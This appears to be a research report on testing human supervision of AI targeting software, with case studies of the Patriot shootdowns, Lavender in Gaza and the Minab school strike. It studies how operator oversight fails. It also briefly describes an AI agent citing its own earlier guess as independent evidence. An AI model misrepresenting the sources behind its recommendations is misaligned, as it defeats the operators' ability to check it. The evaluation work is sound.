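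The simulation is more useful for deciding what to test next. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, describes such testbeds as a way to choose which arrangements are worth testing with people and to identify which variables seem to matter. For the brigade, the simulation is a reason to test the approval arrangement with long queues and unfamiliar terrain, and to try an alternative in which the operator classifies the vehicle first and asks the AI only when unsure. *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* (Volkova, 2026) describes a similar testbed for drone operations, motivated by failures that go unnoticed in routine use and become catastrophic under stress.

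### Planting errors

If testers wait for the software to make its own mistakes, they may wait a long time, and they may not recognise a mistake when it comes. Seeded errors solve both problems, since testers know how many there are and where. The brigade test uses these:

| Kind of error | What testers plant | How a careful operator could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | A lorry carrying pipes, with the label "launcher" | The raw image and a patrol report |
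| Stale intelligence | A 10:00 nomination that rests on a 06:00 image, although the launcher left at 07:30 | The time on the image, or a later drone pass over the empty yard |
| Missed civilians | A house that the software lists as empty, although a family moved in yesterday | Washing on the line in the newest image, or a message from an aid agency |
| Wrong place | Coordinates 300 metres from the vehicle in the image | The map |

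The best source of realistic errors is the mistakes the model made in developmental testing, which testers can reproduce with new vehicles and villages. They have to introduce each error early enough in the data processing that it appears consistently on every screen. If the summary shows a launcher and the map still shows a lorry, the operator may catch a contradiction that would never appear in combat. The confidence scores also have to be realistic, because operators will soon notice if every planted error has a score of 51 per cent.

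Testers should run two checks before the test. In the first, analysts who know the software see 40 errors, half of them real and half planted, and try to pick out the planted ones. If they are right about half the time, the planted errors are convincing. In the second, experienced analysts look for the errors with everything the operator will have and as much time as they want. If they cannot find an error, testers should leave it out of the operator's catch rate. Testers should still count such errors, because they will also occur in combat and even a diligent operator will not catch them.

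The mix of planted errors can decide whether a system passes. Suppose operators catch 95 per cent of wrong identities, 80 per cent of stale images and 40 per cent of missed civilians. If 90 per cent of the planted errors are wrong identities and the rest are evenly divided, the overall catch rate is 91.5 per cent and the system passes. If the three kinds are equally common, the rate is about 72 per cent and the system fails. Testers should therefore weight any overall figure by how often each kind of error occurs in practice, and set a separate pass mark for missed civilians.

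Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that operators are more useful watching for systemic breakdown than second-guessing individual calls under fire. This is persuasive for air defence, but in planned strikes, a strike on a single wrong target can kill a family without any pattern to notice. The two kinds of oversight can coexist, so the brigade test also includes a breakdown. From noon on the last day, the software labels every vehicle under camouflage netting as a launcher, and its error rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent. At 30 nominations an hour, six are wrong. Testers record how many of the wrong nominations the staff approves before somebody reports the pattern or stops using the software.

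### Keeping live weapons out of reach

A planted error is a false target with convincing evidence attached, so it must never reach anyone who could fire on it. The test runs on a copy of the software, using a network with no connection to firing units or the operational target database. Approvals go to a simulated artillery battery. All coordinates lie on a training range or an invented map, so that even if a message reached a firing unit by mistake, it would not direct a weapon at someone's house.

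Hidden tags on the false records help, but they should not be the only barrier, because software can drop a tag when it passes a record to another program. A safety officer with no other role in the test holds the master list of planted errors. If testers planted 360 errors, the officer has to account for all 360 before anyone reconnects the computers. This includes copies in spreadsheets and briefing slides, and anything an AI agent may have stored in its memory.

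The staff has to know that this is an exercise. Operators may also know that the software can be wrong, as they would in combat, but they should not know how many errors testers have planted or when the errors will appear.

### How many errors are enough

If operators catch all 29 errors in a test, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true catch rate is at least 90 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of catching all 29 would be 4.7 per cent (0.9^29), and a lower rate would make it less likely still. A test with 28 errors would be too small, because the chance of catching them all would be 5.2 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit.

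If the software is wrong on 2 per cent of its nominations, it takes about 1,450 nominations to produce 29 errors. At 90 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 36 hours.

This is the smallest test that can support the claim, and a good crew will usually fail it. Operators who really catch 95 per cent of errors have only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. A larger test can allow some misses and still support the same claim:

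| Errors in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a crew with a true catch rate of 95 per cent passes | Nominations needed if 2 per cent are wrong | Nominations needed if 10 per cent are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23 per cent | 1,450 | 290 |
| 46 | 1 | 32 per cent | 2,300 | 460 |
| 179 | 11 | 81 per cent | 8,950 | 1,790 |

An armed force that chooses the 29-error test to save money may therefore reject a good system, or keep repeating the test until the crew passes by chance. If a crew with a true catch rate of 90 per cent takes the test ten times, it has about a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once. Testers should set the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them.

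### When errors are rare

Planting more errors, as in the last column of the table, shortens the test by four-fifths, but it also changes how the people being tested perform. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

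Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The settings differed in other ways too, since people in a study know that someone is checking them, but so do operators in a military test.

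Laboratory work by Wolfe's group suggests that when targets are rare, people become more inclined to conclude that nothing is there, but their ability to tell pictures with a target from pictures without one changes much less. A heavily seeded test would therefore tend to raise the false rejection rate along with the catch rate, so testers should look at both. If targeting followed the same pattern as the mammograms, a crew that caught 88 per cent of errors in a heavily seeded test would catch only 70 per cent in the field.

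There are several ways to deal with this:

- Keep errors at their natural rate and share the work among more operators. This is the cleanest solution, and the brigade test uses it.
- Randomly assign some operators to a queue with 2 per cent errors and others to one with 10 per cent. The difference shows how much the seeding flatters the crew.
- Report the first planted error that each operator meets separately. Once operators have caught one, they know what kind of day it is.
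- Give no feedback until the end, since telling operators about each miss would train them.

Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. A force that plans to insert fictional cases into its operators' work after fielding could reasonably test them at the resulting higher rate, but the test result would hold only while the insertions continued.

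### Ten operators are not two hundred

Suppose that 10 operators each meet 20 planted errors. That looks like 200 observations, but errors that the same person reviews are not independent. A careful operator will catch most of them, and one who has misunderstood the time display will miss every stale image. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if knowing how an operator handled one error reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if it reveals everything. The equivalent number of independent observations is:

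total errors ÷ (1 + (errors per operator − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, this is 200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 200 ÷ 2.9, or about 69.

Whether testers treat the errors as independent can change the test's conclusion. If the operators catch 190 of the 200 errors and testers treat the errors as independent, the result comfortably supports a catch rate of at least 90 per cent. If the 200 errors are equivalent to only 69 independent observations, the same result supports a catch rate of at least about 88 per cent.

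| Operators | Errors each | Total errors | Equivalent independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 69 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 143 |

Adding operators helps far more than lengthening the test. At this correlation, ten operators can provide the equivalent of at most 100 independent errors, however long the test runs.

In the brigade test, 36 operators each encounter 10 errors. Those 360 errors provide about as much statistical information as 189 independent ones, which is enough for the largest test in the earlier table. At the natural error rate of 2 per cent, each operator reviews 500 nominations, which takes just under 17 hours at 30 an hour, or two long shifts. Testing at the natural rate is feasible after all if the force can spare 36 people.

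Results can also cluster by nomination. If all 36 operators see the same 10 errors and one error is very easy to spot, it adds 36 catches to the total. Testers should rotate the errors, so that a vehicle with a correct label in one operator's queue has a wrong label in another's. Operators from the same brigade may also have learned the same bad habits from one instructor. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess until testers have data, so they should run a small pilot. They should analyse the final results with a statistical model that accounts for differences between operators, brigades and errors.

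### Comparing the human, the AI and the team

The catch rate measures how well operators supervise the software, but not whether the force is better off with it. To find that out, testers compare three conditions on similar targets. In the first, operators get the raw images and reports without any AI output. In the second, engineers run the software with nobody reviewing it and count every nomination as approved. In the third, operators work with the software. The set of targets has to include vehicles that the software failed to nominate, because otherwise the comparison leaves out the software's misses.

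The test must also have the team work with the software at its worst. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this approach on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. Each person reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Some cases came with no AI help, some with the AI's prediction of an emergency, some with its notes on the relevant data, and some with both.

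Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. The score rewarded high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others, so this fall presumably means that participants worried more about the others than about the emergency patients. The notes made little difference, even when they did not support the prediction. Neither the nurses nor the AI was better in every case. A test with only accurate predictions would have missed the fall in performance.

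The study was about nursing rather than targeting, and most of the participants were students. But it is much larger than most studies of its kind, and the researchers are concerned with defence as well as medicine. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published by AI Frontiers, they object that standard guidance calls for human oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions. They want every evaluation to include good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

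For the brigade, this means an extra session in which the software is wrong on a fifth of its nominations. Testers normally shuffle the order of sessions so that practice and tiredness do not favour one arm. But operators who have just watched the software fail will distrust it in the next session, which would spoil the measurement at the software's natural error rate. The bad session should therefore come last or use different operators. Putting it last mixes the effects of bad software with those of tiredness. Using different operators costs more, but a force that can afford it should choose that option.

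### Linking what people did to why they did it

A log can show that an operator approved a target four seconds after opening it, but not what the operator was thinking. An interview can reveal the operator's reasoning, although people often reconstruct their reasons afterwards. A survey shows how confident the operator was. Testers learn more if they link all three records of the same decision by giving every nomination and every operator a code that is used in all the records.

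Suppose that the 36 operators miss a total of 60 stale images. The logs show that in 45 cases the operator never opened the page that gives the image's time. In 38 of those 45, the operator rated the target "very likely correct" in the survey. In the interviews, most of these operators explain that they thought a green border around the image meant it was recent, when it actually means the image is sharp. The logs alone would have suggested carelessness, and the survey alone overconfidence, and testers might have responded to either by lecturing the operators. The interviews suggest that the border misled them and should be changed. Testers can check this explanation by changing the border for half of the operators in a later session.

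Operators should state how confident they are when they decide, before anyone tells them the answer. The same day, interviewers should replay the screen recording and ask what the operator believed at each moment, and only then reveal any error. People who already know that a supposed launcher was a lorry tend to remember having had doubts.

Finally, DoD recommends scoping human-factors measurements by what they contribute to mission outcomes. For the brigade, the outcomes are launchers destroyed before they fire, wrong targets struck, civilians harmed and time taken. A single exercise is a poor guide to these because luck plays a large part. The same missed error may send a shell into an empty yard or into a bus that happened to stop there. Testers can run each staff's approved targets through the simulation a thousand times with different traffic and report the average harm. This average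 will show the danger from a staff that misses few errors but always misses the ones near houses.

### From the simulator to the field

The main brigade test is virtual: real operators use their real screens, but a computer generates the village, the launchers and the drone's pictures. Testers therefore know the correct answer for every nomination, and can repeat scenes and plant errors safely. DoD warns that accurate simulation is difficult, and that combining live, virtual and constructive elements can be complex and expensive. A simulated lorry may also be easier to recognise than a real one covered in mud.

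A short live exercise can check the simulator. For three days, one staff works from tents with real radios, while drones photograph real lorries and inflatable launchers on a training range. Testers plant 30 errors and give the same 30 to comparable operators in the simulator. If operators catch 27 in the simulator and 18 in the field, the simulator results are probably too optimistic, and testers have to find out why. The cause might be glare on the screens, constant interruptions or poorer pictures. Thirty errors are too few to support the main claim, but they can reveal a gap of that size.

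Some functions are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. For these, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) describes an approach that it compares to the training of junior doctors. A force fields the least risky function first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. For example, a brigade could let the software label vehicles during ordinary exercises and record, without showing operators, which ones it would have proposed to strike. This yields realistic evidence about the software, but not about how operators would have handled its proposals.

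### What partial realism can rule out

The main objection to such tests is that no exercise reproduces fear, real consequences or an enemy who learns. Operators in a test know that nobody lives in the simulated house and that no rocket will hit them. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Fear may narrow operators' attention to the top of the target list, but someone who knows that a mistake could kill a family may check more carefully than someone in an exercise.

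The mammogram study is some evidence against relying on the second possibility. The radiologists missed more cancers in their normal work, where a patient could die from a miss, than in the study session, so real consequences did not make up for the other differences between the settings.

Besides tiring operators and pressing them for time, testers can add some real consequences by having each staff explain the civilian casualties it caused in the test to a board of senior officers. These officers should come from outside the operators' chain of command, so that operators fear embarrassment but a bad score does not end their careers.

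Testers can imitate an enemy who learns more easily than they can recreate fear. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an adversary can find new ways to exploit a system and comparing that with how quickly its owner can respond. If the opposing team needs two days to invent a decoy that fools both the software and the staff, and the developers need three weeks to correct the model, the enemy has the advantage for most of the month. A real enemy may be slower because it cannot see the staff's screens, or faster because it has more people and a stronger motive. The comparison still helps commanders estimate how long a good test result is likely to remain valid.

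The objection also weakens a pass much more than a failure, because a pass is evidence only about the conditions that testers managed to create. If operators who are rested, have working radios and are not under fire miss 40 per cent of planted errors, anyone who expects them to do better in combat has to explain why. A failed test can also rule out specific claims, for example that operators can see how old an image is, that they have time to check it, or that they notice when the software starts to label every vehicle under netting as a launcher.

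## Failures of supervision in combat

Combat involves fear, real consequences and an unpredictable enemy, which exercises lack. But the correct decisions are not known in advance, so investigators have to reconstruct what the operators saw and why they acted. Investigators published their findings on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but outsiders know about Israel's targeting software in Gaza mostly from anonymous officers. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

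### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air-defence system. Its software classifies each object on radar mainly by how it flies. The system can launch interceptors with or without the crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no valid answer. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was heading toward them and fired.

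In 2004, a British board of inquiry reported several causes. The classification rules were too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily ask others what they were looking at. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

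A human in the loop approved the shot that night. The crew saw a mislabeled symbol on a screen and had access to almost nothing that contradicted it. The failure began in the observe and orient stages, and by the time the crew had to decide, refusing to fire would have meant risking their lives on the assumption that the software was wrong.

On April 2, a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the Tornado shootdown, the unit kept its launchers on standby as a precaution but left the system in automatic mode. When the missile track appeared, an order came to bring the launchers to "ready". The order may have been meant only as preparation, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

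This was a failure in the act stage. The crew could have held fire by keeping the launchers on standby, but they took them off standby, apparently without realising that the system could then fire on the track without any further human decision. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a radar had locked on. The pilot fired at the radar and hit a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

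### What the official findings said about the crews

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. The board considered Patriot a success against ballistic missiles but found that its identification equipment performed poorly, that its batteries shared too little information to build a common picture of the sky, and that the way it operated did not suit the war in Iraq. The Army had designed Patriot for heavy missile attacks, so it was largely automated, and crews learned to trust the software. In Iraq, however, there were nine enemy missiles, all of which Patriot engaged, and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match.

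The ratio of aircraft to missiles affects how often a missile label is right. If Patriot mistook only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, testers would almost certainly never see the error on a range with nine missiles and nine aircraft. With nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, there would be about four such mistakes, so nearly a third of the 13 tracks labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned on the range that a missile label is practically always right would trust the same label far too much in Iraq.

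John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, examined the human side for the Army. He blamed engineers for automating the system's functions without thinking hard about what was left for the operators, and the Army for then training those operators through rote drills that taught them to follow the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he still considered the training inadequate.

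Hawley also reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks long before 2003, and that the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews to expect it. Testing before fielding therefore revealed the most important machine error, but apparently no one tested whether crews could catch it.

Such a test would have been fairly cheap to run in a simulator. Testers could have played recorded air traffic with thousands of friendly aircraft, relabelled a few of them as missiles, switched off the identification reply and cut the line to headquarters. If a crew shot down most of the relabelled aircraft, that would have shown that its approval added little protection. To recreate the conditions of the second shootdown, testers would have needed only to put the system in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and ask the crew what would happen if someone ordered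 the launchers to "ready".

### How Aegis crews limit automatic fire

Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air-defence system, can also fire without approval, but Scharre describes crews using it very differently. Before a mission, the crew writes rules, called doctrine statements, for how the system should treat particular kinds of detected object. A rule might cover only objects below a certain height that approach from one direction at missile speed. The captain approves the rules, and the crew can choose between several modes, from manual control to one in which the system fires by itself at anything that fits the rules. A physical switch can block all launches.

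The crew therefore makes many of its decisions in advance, when there is time to think, and knows which of them the machine is about to carry out. The Patriot crews mostly accepted rules that others had written for a different war. Hawley has credited the Navy with taking training more seriously than the Army does, partly because the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code. The crew misread the data and believed that an Iranian F-14 was descending towards them, so they did not knowingly overrule the system.

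Tight control of the automatic mode does not stop a person from ordering a mistaken shot. This happened in December 2024 on another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, which shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea after the crew mistook it for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information on the ship. This evidence suggests that Aegis practice protects against the Karbala failure, in which nobody knew that the system was about to fire, but much less against the failure that killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody has published error rates for the two systems that would show whether ships or batteries make fewer mistakes per engagement.

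Both systems at least watch a limited area of sky for objects that move in a fairly distinctive way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, but warns that AI-enabled autonomy is now spreading into ground operations and cities. In a city, the objects are people and buildings, and often no physical signature distinguishes the targets from the rest.

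### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on how Israel's army used AI to choose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described three programs to him. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommended buildings as targets. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when a marked person went home. According to investigative reporting cited in cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Gospel recommended sites, including the homes of junior operatives, in greater numbers than human analysts could.

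The officers said that early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right, after which the army approved the list for wide use. By their account, the list held up to 37,000 people, and an officer who received a name typically spent about 20 seconds on it before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One said that he had "zero added-value as a human". People known to have been listed by mistake included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

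At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. What the officers checked matters more than their speed. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and 10 of those 100 are women, checking only the target's sex would catch 10 per cent of the errors. If every real operative is a man, it would also reject no correct names, so an auditor who looked only at the rejections would find every one justified.

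If the testimony is accurate, supervision failed in the decide stage, more because of orders than inattention. The officers said they had permission to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. Just Security similarly summarises the reporting as showing that operators often treated the recommendations as though a human had made the decision. The officers also described later failures. Hours could pass between the alert that a man was at home and the bombing, and sometimes he had left by then and the bomb killed only his family.

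Two parts of this would have been simple to test. Testers could have given officers a few hundred names, including known errors, and allowed some officers 20 seconds per name and others ten minutes. If officers caught 10 per cent of the errors in the shorter time and 60 per cent in the longer, that would have pointed to haste. If they caught 10 per cent in both, more time would not have helped, because they lacked any evidence that could reveal a mistake. To test the home alerts, testers could have checked whether the person was actually home when a bomb would have landed.

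Neither test would have addressed the orders on civilian harm. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Under such a rule, a strike on a correctly identified militant could still have killed many civilians nearby.

The Israeli army rejects most of this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. The denial seems to conflict with a talk in early 2023, in which the head of a data science unit in Israeli military intelligence described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known members of Hamas. But he also said that people made the decisions,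 and because the talk took place before the war, it does not prove how officers used such software during it.

No outside body appears to have examined the software, the sample behind the 90 per cent figure or the approval logs. *The Guardian* also published the testimony, but it received the accounts from Abraham, so its report is not independent confirmation. It is unclear how many of the people on the list the army attacked, how common the 20-second check was outside these officers' units, and how many mistakes a later reviewer stopped. The 10 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as a militant. The six officers' agreement on the main points is substantial evidence that some units worked this way, but it is not enough to estimate an error rate for the whole campaign.

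### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States has been much more open about using AI in its campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. US forces struck about that many targets in the first 24 hours, but nobody has shown that they were the same ones.

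On that first morning, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

US officials put the start of the air campaign at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A resident of Minab told Amnesty that staff began calling parents at around 10 a.m. The provincial governor said that the school was hit at 10.45, but a teacher who survived told an interviewer that the first missile struck at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. By these accounts, families were converging on the school during an interval of an hour or more between the start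 of the campaign and the strike. It is not publicly known whether anyone on the US side was watching the school during that time or could still have diverted the missiles.

### What role old data and AI played at Minab

The evidence that the targeting data was outdated is fairly strong. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible for the Tomahawk cruise missile strike, and that outdated targeting data may have caused it. Reuters (2026) cited two sources for the outdated data, and two sources confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial findings pointed to a US strike. The sources are unnamed officials, and the three outlets may have spoken to the same people, but later reports added details consistent with these accounts.

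An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but targeting staff missed it because their systems were not connected, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before using it. The school was also not hard to find, as it had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

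AI's role is much less certain. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published a week after the first findings, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts. They said that the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States had built up over decades, and that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison, which might have shown the new walls and separate entrance that divided the school from the base.

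Albergotti goes further and says AI would be unlikely to make this error. That is plausible for software that compares fresh images or searches the web, but software that receives only the old record would repeat the mistake. Even if people made mistakes in building a list, the software that later ranked it may also have contributed to the failure, because it can rank an outdated entry as highly as a current one.

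David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He was giving his own assessment and did not say that the AI had made an error. The evidence so far supports old data as a cause, but it does not establish that AI chose the school or that the strike would not have happened without AI.

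Lawfare argues that the problem is the Pentagon's conduct, not whether AI was involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would breach the duty to verify targets regardless of the software used. EconoTimes reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object.

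### What a test could have revealed before Minab

Supervision at Minab seems to have failed in the orient stage, well before anyone approved a strike. The commander who saw the target presumably saw a military compound, because the record listed it as one. The commander could have answered every question on a quiz about the display correctly and still been wrong about the target.

A test would have had to start with the target list. Auditors could have drawn 200 entries at random and checked each against a recent image and an internet search. If 4 had changed use, the best estimate would be 2 per cent, or about 20 wrong targets among the first 1,000, although a sample of that size is compatible with anything from about 5 to 50. Even with that uncertainty, a commander could conclude that the list needs checking before a war.

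Testers could then have seeded an exercise with compounds in which one building had become a school or a clinic, and varied where the evidence of the change appeared. Half the crews would see the analyst's note beside the target, and the other half would have to find it in a separate database. If the first group caught most of the errors and the second group almost none, the problem would be the interface. AI might well help bring such information together. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a video quoted by KTVZ that work now done in Maven used to involve people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

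The pace of the campaign is a weak excuse here. If a fresh check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, which 21 analysts on twelve-hour shifts could finish in the two days before the campaign. The school could not move, so taking time to check it would not have risked losing the target. Some checks would take much longer, and the full list was surely larger than the first day's targets, but the attacking force chose the date and therefore how much time its analysts had.

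It may also have had fewer people to do the checking. Soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to help prevent accidental strikes on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began. These facts don't prove that a fuller staff would have examined this target, but they do bear on how seriously a crew would expect its superiors to take a refusal.

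### The September 2026 hearing

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon, which does not seem to have replied publicly to the testimony.

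The closest to an answer came six months earlier, in March, when Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*). Some lawmakers find that sufficient. Representative Rob Wittman told NOTUS that he was confident there was a human in the loop (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*).

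Cooper's statement does not answer the witnesses, who did not say that humans had stopped approving strikes. Humans appear to have kept formal authority in all three cases, though in one instance, the Patriot at Karbala, they exercised it without knowing. The Tornado and, if the officers are right, Lavender support the witnesses' claim better than Minab does, because a person might have approved the same outdated target at Minab without any AI. To rebut the claim, the Pentagon would have to publish something like a catch rate.

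### Machine, interface, tempo and orders

The table sorts the likely causes. The Lavender entries are based on the officers' testimony, which the army disputes, and the Minab entries are based on leaks from an unfinished or unpublished investigation.

| | Machine or data | Interface | Tempo | Orders and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Aircraft classified as a missile | Little on the screen to contradict the label | About a minute | Drills taught crews to trust the system |
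| F/A-18 | False missile track | "Ready" launchers meant automatic fire | Probably seconds to minutes | Order to make launchers ready |
| Lavender | About one name in ten wrong | Unknown | About 20 seconds, by choice | Permission to skip the evidence |
| Minab | Outdated record; AI's part unresolved | Analyst's note in an unconnected system | Days available, but a very long list | Warnings to verify reportedly ignored |

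Every row starts with a wrong input, but the wrong input alone was never enough to cause the failure. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have held fire if it had had a working link to headquarters. Better software alone would have helped most in the Patriot cases, where the enemy's missiles really did leave no time to check. A more accurate Lavender list would have contained fewer wrong names, but the human check would have been no more meaningful. At Minab, the easiest remedy was to recheck an old file.

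The cases differ most in the tempo column. The speed of an Iraqi missile determined how quickly the Patriot crews had to decide. In Gaza and in the first days of the Iran war, the attacker largely set its own pace, so commanders could have slowed down but did not.

### Limits of the evidence from combat

The most obvious problem is secrecy. More than 120 days after Minab, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams (2026). NOTUS reports that even the leaders of the House defence committees do not know how the military is using AI against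 Iran.

Outsiders also hear about an unrepresentative set of failures. A strike that kills allied pilots or a hundred children leads to an inquiry. A strike that destroys a lorry carrying pipes on an empty road usually doesn't, and the force may record the lorry as a destroyed launcher. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are common, but testers should always include the kinds of error they involve.

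It can be hard to connect AI with a particular death even when the military admits to using it. Newswav describes Abdul-Rahman, who died in the US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, as the first known civilian killed in a series of strikes acknowledged to have involved AI. AI helped with dozens of attacks, but that doesn't show whether it contributed to the one that killed him.

The largest gap in accident reports is the number of errors that operators caught. Suppose a force learns of three wrong strikes in a month. Its software may have made three errors, none of which operators caught, or 300, of which they caught 297. The catch rate is zero in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, but the force sees three wrong strikes in both. Accident reports can show that a particular kind of failure happens, and sometimes why. They cannot show how often supervision works without records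 of the rejected recommendations and a check of which rejections were right.

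## Keeping test evidence valid after fielding

An armed force that wants to know how often supervision works in combat has to keep its own records, because accident reports leave out the errors that operators caught. It also has to keep testing, because a good test result goes out of date. A brigade staff that caught 92 per cent of its software's errors in March may catch far fewer in September, even if the software has not changed.

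### How a passed test expires

The table starts with a staff that passed at 92 per cent and changes one thing at a time. The numbers are invented examples.

| What changes | Example | Catch rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An update removes most of the obvious errors, so more of the remaining ones are subtle | 83 per cent |
| The agent's memory | In a quarter of errors, the software now cites its own earlier guess as a second source, and operators catch 52 per cent of these | 82 per cent |
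| Operators' habits | Operators skim 30 per cent of nominations and catch 42 per cent of the errors in them | 77 per cent |
| The crew | Half of the tested operators have left, and their replacements catch 76 per cent | 84 per cent |
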